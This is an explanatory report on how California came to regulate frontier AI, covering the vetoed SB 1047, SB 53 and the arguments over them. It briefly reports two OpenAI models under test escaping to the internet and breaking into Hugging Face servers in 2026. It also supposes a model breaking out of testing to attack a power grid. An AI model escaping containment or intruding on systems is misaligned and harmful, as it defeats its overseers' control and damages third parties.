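# From the veto of SB 1047 to SB 53 in force: how California came to regulate frontier AI, 2024 to 2026

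## Background: frontier models, liability and how a California bill becomes law

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the first American statute on the subject, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law requires companies that build such models to publish how they handle catastrophic risk and to report certain serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report safety concerns.

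In 2024 the Legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor to SB 53 by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut down their models and submit to audits. Governor Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of researchers, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, for advice. The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener's office then brought SB 53 closer to its recommendations (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law*).

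### Frontier models and training compute

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad range of data so that people can use it for many different tasks, from drafting letters to checking software. The models behind ChatGPT and Gemini are examples. In everyday usage, a frontier model is one of the most advanced foundation models available at a given time. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a legislative hearing briefing from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI among the developers of today's leading systems.

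Because "most advanced" is too vague for a statute, both California bills relied on training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication (Our World in Data, *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems*). Under SB 53, a foundation model is a frontier model if its training takes more than 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The developer must count the original training run and any fine-tuning (further training on new data) that it does afterwards.

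Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost $104 million. The estimate assumes the use of Nvidia's H100, then the newest chip for training, which can perform about 2,000 trillion low-precision operations a second. A well-run training job gets perhaps 40 percent of that, or 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour per chip. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 34.7 million chip-hours, equivalent to running 20,000 chips day and night for 72 days. At $2 per chip-hour, this costs $69 million, which Clark multiplied by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs.

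A later estimate for a real model comes out close to that. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and roughly 5 × 10^26 operations, and cost $490 million, or $98 million per 10^26 operations. The two estimates agree partly because both assume a price of about $2 per chip-hour, and Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. Still, the computing alone clearly costs on the order of $100 million per 10^26 operations.

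Few companies can spend that much on one model, but the sum has become small for those at the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A training run at the threshold would have taken about a quarter of its 2023 spending, but only about one percent of its spending in those three months of 2026.

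When Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, no known model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, the bill's compute threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, as the first. Because the compute behind frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, a fixed threshold covers more models over time. In May 2025, Epoch forecast that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80.

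Lawmakers and industry disagreed early about how well compute serves as a stand-in for a model's capability. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for the bill's April hearing, includes Wiener's argument that a model's average performance rises predictably with compute, although performance on any one task is harder to predict. He said the largest existing models had used only about 10^25 operations, so anything past 10^26 would be new territory, and it would be prudent to test it for dangerous capabilities. A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce replied that small models can pose greater risks than large ones and that any compute threshold would be obsolete within a year.

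The coalition's predicted date was too early, since a year later the threshold still covered only a few models. Its other objection, that compute cannot show which models are dangerous, is harder to dismiss. A compute threshold does show where new capabilities are likely to appear first, and a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. The working group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) therefore describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to draw scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

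Other governments had chosen similar thresholds. President Biden's executive order on AI used 10^26 operations for its reporting rules. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25, which costs about $10 million by Clark's method, so it reaches many more companies. SB 1047 added a training-cost threshold of $100 million. At 2024 prices this was nearly equivalent to 10^26 operations, but $100 million would buy more operations as computing got cheaper.

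### How a bill moves through the Legislature

California's Legislature has two houses, a Senate of 40 members and an Assembly of 80, and works in two-year sessions, according to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*. "SB" stands for Senate Bill and "AB" for Assembly Bill. Anyone may suggest a law, but only a legislator can introduce a bill. Each member can introduce at most 35 bills per session, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. The Legislature's lawyers, the Office of Legislative Counsel, draft the text.

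A committee may not act on a bill until 30 days after its introduction. The Rules Committee then assigns the bill to one or more policy committees, whose staff write a public analysis and whose members hear witnesses and vote. Much of the bargaining over wording happens at this stage. For example, the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of SB 1047 criticized the bill for not clearly defining which models it would cover, and recorded Wiener's commitment to improve the definition. A bill that would cost the state money must also get through an appropriations committee. The full house then votes. An ordinary bill needs 21 votes in the Senate, according to the California State Senate's *How a Bill Becomes Law in California*, and 41 in the Assembly.

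The other house then repeats the procedure. If it amends the bill, the first house must vote on whether to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. SB 53 took this route. The Senate had approved an earlier version 37 to 0. The Assembly's privacy committee then heard a six-day-old version on September 11, 2025, according to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Two days later the Senate accepted the Assembly's text by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The earlier unanimous vote is therefore a poor guide to senators' views of the final law.

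A bill that clears both houses goes to the governor, who can sign it, veto it or let it become law without a signature. The governor normally has 12 days to decide, or 30 at the end of the session (Micheli, 2025, *An Introduction to the California Legislature and the Legislative Process*). Two-thirds of each house can override a veto, but overrides are "extremely rare" (California Budget & Policy Center, *How California Policies Are Made*). In practice, a veto kills even a bill that passed by large majorities, and a legislator who wants to try again has to write one the governor will sign. Most laws take effect on the following January 1.

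### The main actors

Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047, then convened the working group and later signed SB 53. Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both bills. Attorney General Rob Bonta is the state's chief lawyer, and only his office can sue for penalties when a developer breaks SB 53's publication and reporting rules.

The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or Cal OES, receives the incident reports that developers must file under SB 53, along with summaries of how they assess the risks of using their own models internally. The agency has a role in disasters of all kinds and houses the state's center for coordinating defense against cyberattacks. SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to fine a developer or stop the release of a model.

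### Four legal tools

A duty of care requires people to take the precautions that a reasonable person would take in their place, and to pay compensation if they fail to and someone gets hurt as a result. For example, a driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message owes the cyclist compensation. Statutes don't have to list every careless act in advance, because a court decides afterwards what care the situation called for. This makes the rule flexible but also uncertain, since a company may learn exactly what precautions it should have taken only when it loses a lawsuit.

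A mandated safety measure is a specific precaution that the law requires in advance. For example, a landlord who fails to install required smoke alarms breaks the law even if there is never a fire. Another example is SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to carry out a full shutdown, which means halting the training and operation of a model and any derivatives under their control. Such rules are easy to check, but they depend on legislators knowing in advance which precaution will work.

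A disclosure duty requires people to give out information but does not otherwise restrict what they do. A restaurant chain that must print calorie counts, for example, may still sell a 2,000-calorie dessert. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure, but it also requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

A civil penalty is a sum that a court orders a wrongdoer to pay to the state. It carries no prison term and does not compensate victims. If a gas station's pumps deliver less fuel than they show, the Attorney General can sue the owner for a penalty without finding a driver who can prove a loss. Civil penalties usually give people a reason to obey some other rule, such as a requirement to install a device or publish a document. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation.

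### The law that already applied

California's ordinary negligence law already applied to AI developers before either bill. Section 1714(a) of the state's Civil Code, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714*, makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause to others through "want of ordinary care or skill". Compensation is reduced to the extent that injured people brought the harm on themselves. The California Supreme Court observed in *Rowland v. Christian* (1968) that the section had not changed since 1872. It contains no exception for software or AI, and the Senate committee's analysis of SB 1047 listed it as existing law.

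In 2023, someone injured by an AI system could sue its developer, but winning would have been harder. A plaintiff in a negligence case has to show that the defendant failed to take ordinary care and that this failure caused the harm. Ordinary care is difficult to judge for a new technology because there is little settled practice to compare against. If a criminal had misused the model, the developer could argue that the criminal, not the company, caused the harm. Negligence law also applies mostly after an injury, so it offers little help if the injury is a catastrophe that no company could pay for.

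Both bills were written to leave this law in place. Under SB 53, the bill's duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing rights or remedies, and the March 2024 version of SB 1047 had a clause to the same effect. The dispute was over what, if anything, to add to ordinary negligence law for a small number of very large models.

### Main events, February 2024 to December 2026

- February 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047.
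- August 2024: The Legislature passes SB 1047.
- September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and turns to outside experts for advice.
- January 2025: Wiener introduces SB 53.
- June 2025: The working group publishes its final report.
- September 13, 2025: The Senate accepts the Assembly's amendments and sends SB 53 to Newsom.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- January 1, 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
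- July 9 to 13, 2026: Two OpenAI models under test reach the open internet and break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- November 2026: A state report proposes to bring back shutdown powers and outside audits.
- By December 2026: California has a further law, SB 813, under which it will certify private bodies to assess AI models for safety risks.

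## SB 1047 as the Legislature passed it

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28, 2024, by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day by 30 votes to 9, according to the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Most of the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), sets out what a company must do before training a very large model, before releasing it and for as long as people use it. Shorter parts deal with data centers, a new state board, a public computing cluster and employees who report dangers. Newsom vetoed the bill, so none of it took effect.

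### Which models the bill covered

A new model was a covered model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing power was worth more than $100 million. The developer estimated the value, but had to use the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. A company with cheap data centers of its own therefore could not get under the $100 million threshold by counting only what it had spent.

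Both conditions had to hold. By Clark's figures, a training run free of bugs and failures would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million. The bill did not settle whether failed runs counted toward the total.

Someone who fine-tuned an existing covered model became the developer of a new one if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At Clark's price of $2 per chip-hour, that much computing costs about $21 million, so in 2024 the $10 million floor would rarely have made a difference. The floor mattered more for later years, because from 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could change both compute thresholds, but the dollar amounts could only rise with inflation. Even if the agency lowered the thresholds sharply, a person who spent $9 million on fine-tuning would have had no duties as a developer.

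A developer's duties extended to "covered model derivatives", meaning copies and modified versions of its model. It remained responsible for versions that other people fine-tuned, provided the fine-tuning stayed below the threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) expresses doubt that any developer could guarantee safety across so much fine-tuning. According to leaked figures, which the document treats with caution, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. OpenAI says that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens is enough to start changing a model's behavior.

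The bill's final wording was less clear about cheap fine-tuning. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a literal reading left out anything cheaper. Developers still had to test for cheap fine-tuning, because the bill separately required them to assess the risks of later modifications of any kind.

### Critical harm

Nearly every duty in the bill referred to "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them. Harm on that scale also counted if a model caused it while acting with limited human oversight, through conduct that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally, recklessly or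 with gross negligence. Other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity counted too. The bill gave no number for "mass casualties".

A harm counted only if a covered model or a derivative had "caused or materially enabled" it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, Calvin explained that a harm would still count if a model combined obscure virology papers into a workable plan for a bioweapon, since only a specialist could have done the same with those papers.

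An earlier draft had a broader exception, for any harm that would not have been significantly harder to cause without the model. The Assembly committee's staff pointed out that this might exempt a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its maker could have stabbed people just as easily without it.

### Duties before training

Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, misuse and unsafe modification. The protections had to suit the risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled and well-funded attackers who try to gain lasting access to an organization's systems.

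The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol setting out how it would manage the model's risks throughout the model's life. The protocol had to describe precautions that would amount to reasonable care against critical harm, and a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it.

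Once it had a protocol, the developer had to implement it as written, put senior staff in charge of compliance and review it every year. It also had to publish a copy and send one to the Attorney General. It could black out passages to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, but the Attorney General could demand the full version. The bill left the choice of particular tests and security measures to the developer.

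### Full shutdown and released weights

Before training a model, developers also had to be able to promptly carry out a full shutdown of it and any derivatives under their control.

The bill required developers to describe in their protocols the circumstances in which they would have to shut a model down, but did not list any itself. Because developers also had to implement their protocols, they were bound by the conditions they set. When shutting a model down, they had to consider whether this could disrupt critical infrastructure, as it might if an electricity company depended on the model.

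The shutdown duty worried developers who release their models' weights for anyone to download, because they cannot switch off copies running on other people's computers. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that an earlier draft would discourage companies from releasing weights by forcing them to build shutdown mechanisms into the models themselves. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection responded in June by excluding derivatives outside the developer's control. Its staff explained that a company could put the shutdown mechanism in the hardware that trains or runs a model. The June wording still referred simply to "a covered model", but the final text limited the duty to covered models the developer controlled.

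As a result, a developer had no duty to shut down copies of released weights that other people were running, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the August text. The other duties still applied before release. The developer had to consider what people might do with the weights, including removing the model's safeguards. If releasing the weights would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the developer could not release them.

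### Duties before use or release

After training, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records of its tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place and to make sure that people could trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to the model.

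The bill required developers to meet these duties before using a model for anything other than training, reasonable evaluation or compliance with the law. A company that wanted its own engineers to write software with a new model would therefore have had to complete the assessment first, even if no customer had access.

The bill barred such use, and any release, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This was the bill's strictest rule, since it could keep a finished model off the market. But it did not require developers to prove that a model was safe or to get state approval before releasing it. The developer judged the risk first, and a court could later decide that it had judged wrongly.

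In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, how rigorously it had investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. None of these factors would have been conclusive. Evidence of common practice would have helped a developer's case, but showing that its rivals were equally careless would not have been enough.

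### Audits, statements and incident reports

The bill required a developer to hire an outside auditor every year from January 1, 2026, to check its compliance with these duties. The auditor was to have access to unredacted documents, report any violations, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls. The developer then had to publish the report, with redactions allowed on the same grounds as for the protocol. The Government Operations Agency had until January 1, 2027, to issue binding audit rules, so the first audits might have relied only on auditors' general best practices.

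The developer also had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days of first using or releasing the model, and another every year while the model remained in use. The statement, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, had to assess the critical harms the model might cause and the risk that the company's protocol would fail to prevent them.

Incident reports were due much faster. A developer had 72 hours after learning of an "artificial intelligence safety incident", or after learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened, to report it to the Attorney General. The California Legislature defined such an incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", and listed four ways in which this could happen:

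- a covered model or derivative "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user";
- "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape of the model weights";
- "the critical failure of technical or administrative controls", including controls that limit people's ability to modify the model;
- "unauthorized use" of a covered model or derivative "to cause or materially enable critical harm".

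The duty to report incidents covered unreleased models as well as released ones, and it applied even if nobody was hurt. For example, if a model broke out of its test environment and started attacking a power grid's computers, the developer would have had to report it even if engineers stopped the attack in time.

Minor misbehavior still would not have qualified, because an incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm. A model that sent an email nobody had asked for would have been acting on its own, but the email alone would hardly have made mass casualties more likely. Many real cases would have fallen between minor misbehavior and a clear increase in risk, and the developer would have had to make the initial judgment within three days.

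### Checks on data center customers

SB 1047 also placed duties on companies that operated large computing clusters, whether or not they developed AI. A cluster counted if it had a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, had very fast internal connections and was suitable for training AI. Reaching that capacity would take about 50,000 Nvidia H100s at the chip speed Clark used.

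When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to find out who the customer was, how it was paying and what it wanted the computing for. The operator also had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and repeat the checks each time the customer returned for that much computing. Banks follow similar "know your customer" rules to detect money laundering. The operator had to keep records of its checks for seven years and provide them to the Attorney General on request.

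The bill also required operators to be able to promptly shut down any resources that such a customer was using to train or run models. This would have let someone other than the developer stop a model running on a large commercial cluster, but not a copy on a smaller cluster or a company's private servers.

### The Board of Frontier Models and CalCompute

The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside the Government Operations Agency. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee would have appointed the other two members. The bill barred members from having a financial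 interest in any company that the board regulated.

The board's job would have been to approve the agency's updated compute thresholds, binding rules for auditors and guidance on preventing critical harm. Developers would have had to consider the guidance, which would not have been binding. The board would not have licensed models or investigated developers.

The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster that would have given researchers and others access to computing power they could not otherwise afford. A group of 14 people from universities, labor organizations, public-interest groups and elsewhere would have planned the cluster, which would preferably have been set up within the University of California, and reported to the Legislature by January 1, 2026. Even the planning depended on the Legislature funding it in a later budget.

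### Whistleblower protection

Under the bill, developers and their contractors could not stop employees from taking safety concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so. The employee needed reasonable cause to believe either that the developer was breaking the bill's safety rules or that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground applied even if the company was breaking no law and the model was not a covered model. The protection extended to contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

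The bill would also have required developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints, open to both their own employees and contractors' staff. Anyone who used it would have received monthly updates on the investigation. Every quarter, the company would have had to share complaints with the directors and officers not implicated in them, which would have made it harder for a manager to suppress a warning.

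### Enforcement and penalties

Only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking the safety rules. The bill gave injured people no right to sue beyond what negligence law already allowed. An employee who suffered retaliation could also ask a court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something.

The bill let the Attorney General act before a disaster, but the remedies depended on what had happened. A court could impose a civil penalty on a developer for breaking the safety rules only if the violation had caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to reach the $500 million threshold for critical harm. These penalties were to apply from January 1, 2026.

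The bill did not attach the same condition to injunctions, so the Attorney General could have sought one before any harm occurred. But as Calvin noted, California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the market cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for each later one. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, just at the edge of the bill's coverage, three situations show how this would have worked:

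| What the developer did | Maximum civil penalty | What else the Attorney General could seek |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped an annual audit, with no harm and no imminent threat | None | A court order to carry out the audit, if the court found a threat of irreparable injury |
| Neglected security, so that thieves stole the weights and used the model to destroy a company's data | $10 million | Damages and an order to improve security |
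| Committed a second violation that caused similar harm | $30 million | Damages and a further order |

If all three happened, the penalties could have reached $40 million. For a model as expensive as Grok 4, which cost an estimated $490 million to train, the maximum would have been $49 million for a first violation and $147 million for a later one. A first penalty of $10 million would have been only 2 percent of the $500 million in damage that made a cyberattack a critical harm. Damages, which the bill did not cap, were therefore the larger financial threat to a developer.

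Cluster operators faced much smaller penalties, of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a $10 million limit for related violations. Auditors who deliberately or recklessly broke the audit rules faced penalties on the same scale. The bill also voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability onto its users, and let courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying.

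### How the bill changed during 2024

Many of these provisions were weaker than the ones Wiener had first proposed. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, the March version relied on a "positive safety determination". Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. If it could, it had to certify that determination under penalty of perjury and was then exempt from most of the other duties. Otherwise, it had to adopt a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. The March version also covered models below the compute threshold if they were likely to perform as well as those above it.

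Wiener later renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and relaxed its standard. Developers no longer had to rule out a hazardous capability and needed only "reasonable assurance" that a model had none, according to the digests of successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). The Chamber of Commerce called even this a catch-22, because a company had to decide on the exemption before training a model but could not test the model until afterward.

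In June the Assembly privacy committee removed the exemption. This solved the Chamber's problem but required every developer of a covered model to meet the full set of duties. The committee also made outside audits mandatory from 2028 and replaced a duty to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models with a clear ban.

The amendments Wiener announced on August 15 mostly favored developers. They dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have reviewed developers' annual certifications, advised the Attorney General on possible violations and published anonymized incident reports. They assigned the work on thresholds, guidance and audit rules to the Government Operations Agency, and directed developers' statements and incident reports to the Attorney General. The amendments also removed the penalty of perjury, changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", the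 standard negligence law already used, and dropped the requirement that developers and cloud providers publish uniform prices. One change was stricter on developers, moving the start of annual audits up from 2028 to 2026.

The August amendments also changed when the state could punish a developer. Under the March version, the Attorney General could seek a penalty for a violation that had harmed no one, but could get a court-ordered shutdown only after harm or an imminent threat. The final bill allowed penalties only after harm or an imminent threat, and no longer listed shutting down or deleting a model among the orders a court could make. A court could still have issued an ordinary injunction ordering a developer to stop using a model.

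## The campaign over SB 1047 and the veto

The Senate first approved SB 1047 on May 21, 2024, by 32 votes to 1, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Most of the August amendments favored developers, but nine senators and 16 Assembly members opposed the bill in the final votes late that month. It still passed by large majorities, but the Assembly's 48 votes in favor were six short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Newsom's decision was therefore likely to be final, and both sides aimed much of their campaign at him.

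### Opponents

OpenAI, Google and Meta all objected to the bill. In a letter of August 21, OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it shared his aim of safe development but thought the federal government should regulate frontier models. Wiener replied that the company had not criticized a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because OpenAI made no case against safety testing, shutdown powers or audits in themselves, though it did object to California agencies policing weapons risks. Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener, and ThePrint reported Meta's warning that the bill would make California a worse place to develop and release AI.

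Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, sent Wiener its objections on August 2. The mid-August amendments resolved some of them. Later appeals went to Newsom. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, and seven other groups asked him in August to veto the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other business associations did the same in September.

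Eight California Democrats in Congress, who seldom comment on state bills, opposed SB 1047. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, led the group, which also included Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. In their August 15 letter, they called the methods for understanding and reducing AI risks immature, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, also opposed the bill.

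Lofgren supported parts of the bill. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Assembly's Speaker that they supported the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, and that the new public reporting rules were an improvement.

### Supporters

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Their joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), lists the other backers, including the service employees' union SEIU, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the California Federation of Labor Unions, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies and several start-ups. The sponsors also put support among California voters at 77 percent, but they did not give the wording of the poll question, and answers about an unfamiliar bill depend heavily on how the pollster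 describes it.

Elon Musk wrote on X that California "should probably pass" the bill, in a post that iSideWith reproduces. His company xAI soon crossed the bill's compute threshold, so the bill would have affected him.

AI researchers disagreed about the bill. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are two of the most cited scientists in the field. An *Open Letter* asking for a veto gathered 228 signatures, some of them duplicates. The signers included Yann LeCun of New York University, Ion Stoica of Berkeley and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, along with many founders, engineers and investors.

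### Anthropic's qualified letter

Anthropic neither opposed the bill nor fully endorsed it. It proposed amendments in July and considered the August text about halfway between the version it had proposed and the original. In a letter to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain.

Anthropic rated honesty with the public as the bill's greatest benefit. Several companies already had voluntary safety policies, but nothing specifically prevented them from misleading the public about those policies or their test results. Anthropic also liked that the bill tied a developer's liability to the quality of its safety protocol, because this would reward companies for finding precautions that worked.

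Anthropic worried most about enforcement before any harm had occurred, through injunctions and the state's rules for auditors. It also considered the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents too short and the whistleblower protections too broad. It blamed the bill's supporters for some of the opposition because it thought they had realized too late how much burdensome or illogical rules could damage their cause.

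Anthropic expected to have to comply with SB 1047 and called the burden feasible. This is evidence against the prediction that the bill would drive leading developers out of California. It is weaker evidence about start-ups that build on model weights released by other companies, and much of the opposition came from these start-ups.

### Open-weight models and start-ups

When a company releases a model's weights, others can build on the model without paying to train it. In a letter to Wiener on August 7 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), Lofgren argued that developers would stop releasing weights if SB 1047 held them responsible for what strangers did with the models. She added that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, had just advised the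 government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them for now.

Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill would also cover start-ups directly. It pointed out that several had raised well over $100 million to train models, and that at least three existing models exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, the bill's threshold for fine-tuning. Neither fact supports the claim. A company may spread $100 million over many training runs. The three models passed 3 × 10^25 operations over their entire training, but the threshold applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and nobody knew of a covered model in August 2024.

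Bengio and colleagues replied that few start-ups could afford a $100 million training run. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi answered the members of Congress on behalf of Encode Justice. He noted that the shutdown duty applied only to models under the developer's control, and that anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a model took over responsibility for the result.

This answers the concern about a shutdown switch in released models, but not the concern about the indirect effect on start-ups. Most fine-tuning costs far less than $10 million, so the original developer would have had to plan for almost everything that others might do with its weights. The harm to start-ups would have depended on how often careful developers decided that releasing the weights was too risky, and neither side estimated how often that would happen.

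### Liability for what users do

The California Chamber of Commerce compared the bill to a law that requires engine designers to guarantee that nobody will build a dangerous car around their engine and holds them "automatically liable" if someone does. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told Roll Call that a developer could test its model properly and still be liable if someone else modified it and caused harm. NetChoice wanted the law to punish the people who misuse models.

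The Chamber's comparison misdescribed the final text, which required reasonable care rather than a guarantee. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that the bill did not make companies strictly liable, meaning liable even if they had done nothing wrong. Surman's developer would have had a good defense if its tests and safeguards had been reasonable. A company could already be liable under ordinary negligence law for failing to guard against foreseeable misuse by others, and Anthropic read the bill as clarifying that law.

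The Chamber argued more persuasively that the meaning of "reasonable" was uncertain. It asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not rule out that a third party would use it to cause a critical harm. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, extended this argument in a comment attached to the *Open Letter*. He predicted that companies would copy one another's precautions to protect themselves in court, and that safety practice would stay as it was in 2024.

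Anthropic expected the opposite, because a company with better precautions would be in a stronger legal position. The bill's text gave some support to this view, since common industry practice was only one of several factors for a court to consider. But nervous company lawyers might still have chosen a familiar precaution over a better one.

### Models or uses

NetChoice said the bill's basic mistake was regulating "model development instead of misuse". Andreessen Horowitz said American law usually regulates technology when it reaches consumers and leaves research alone. It added that federal law already made it a crime to build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. Lofgren and Eshoo proposed controlling the physical tools a weapon-maker needs. They and the other House members also wanted legislators to start with harms that were already happening, such as deepfake pornography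 and scams.

Gandhi agreed that those harms needed laws, but saw no reason to choose between addressing them and addressing catastrophic risks. The Legislature was considering separate bills on deepfakes and misinformation at the same time, so SB 1047 did not have to cover everything.

Criminal penalties are also a weak protection against the harms SB 1047 targeted. Someone planning a mass killing may not care about prison, and punishing them afterwards does not help the victims. Controls on laboratory equipment and materials could make biological weapons harder to build, but would do little against a cyberattack on a power grid. In such cases, the developer's precautions may be the last safeguard before an attack.

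The strength of the argument depends on how serious the danger is, and in 2024 the evidence was thin on both sides. NetChoice correctly noted that nobody had used a foundation model to cause mass casualties, but the bill concerned models more powerful than any in existence, and the absence of past casualties could not show that those models would be safe. Gandhi's best examples were also modest. He cited a study in which researchers had turned GPT-4 into a system with rudimentary website-hacking skills, and reports that AI systems had given practical help with acquiring biological weapons.

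### State law on a national matter

OpenAI argued that biological and nuclear threats were national security matters, for which the federal government had the expertise and the intelligence agencies. It said that if states competed with the federal government for the few specialists, neither would have enough, and that separate state laws would leave companies with different rules in different states. Lofgren and Eshoo recalled that they had defended California's privacy and clean air laws against preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, but they thought the state should defer to the federal government in this case.

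Andreessen Horowitz also objected to the bill under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that bars a state from burdening trade between states out of proportion to the local benefit. The firm complained that the bill was not even limited to developers that did business in California. Bengio and colleagues read it as applying only to companies that did, wherever they had their headquarters. Because the bill was vetoed, no court had to decide the question.

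Supporters mostly conceded that a federal law would be better, but did not expect one. Anthropic thought serious misuse might be only one to three years away, so it feared that Congress would not act in time. Gandhi pointed out that Congress could override California whenever it passed its own law.

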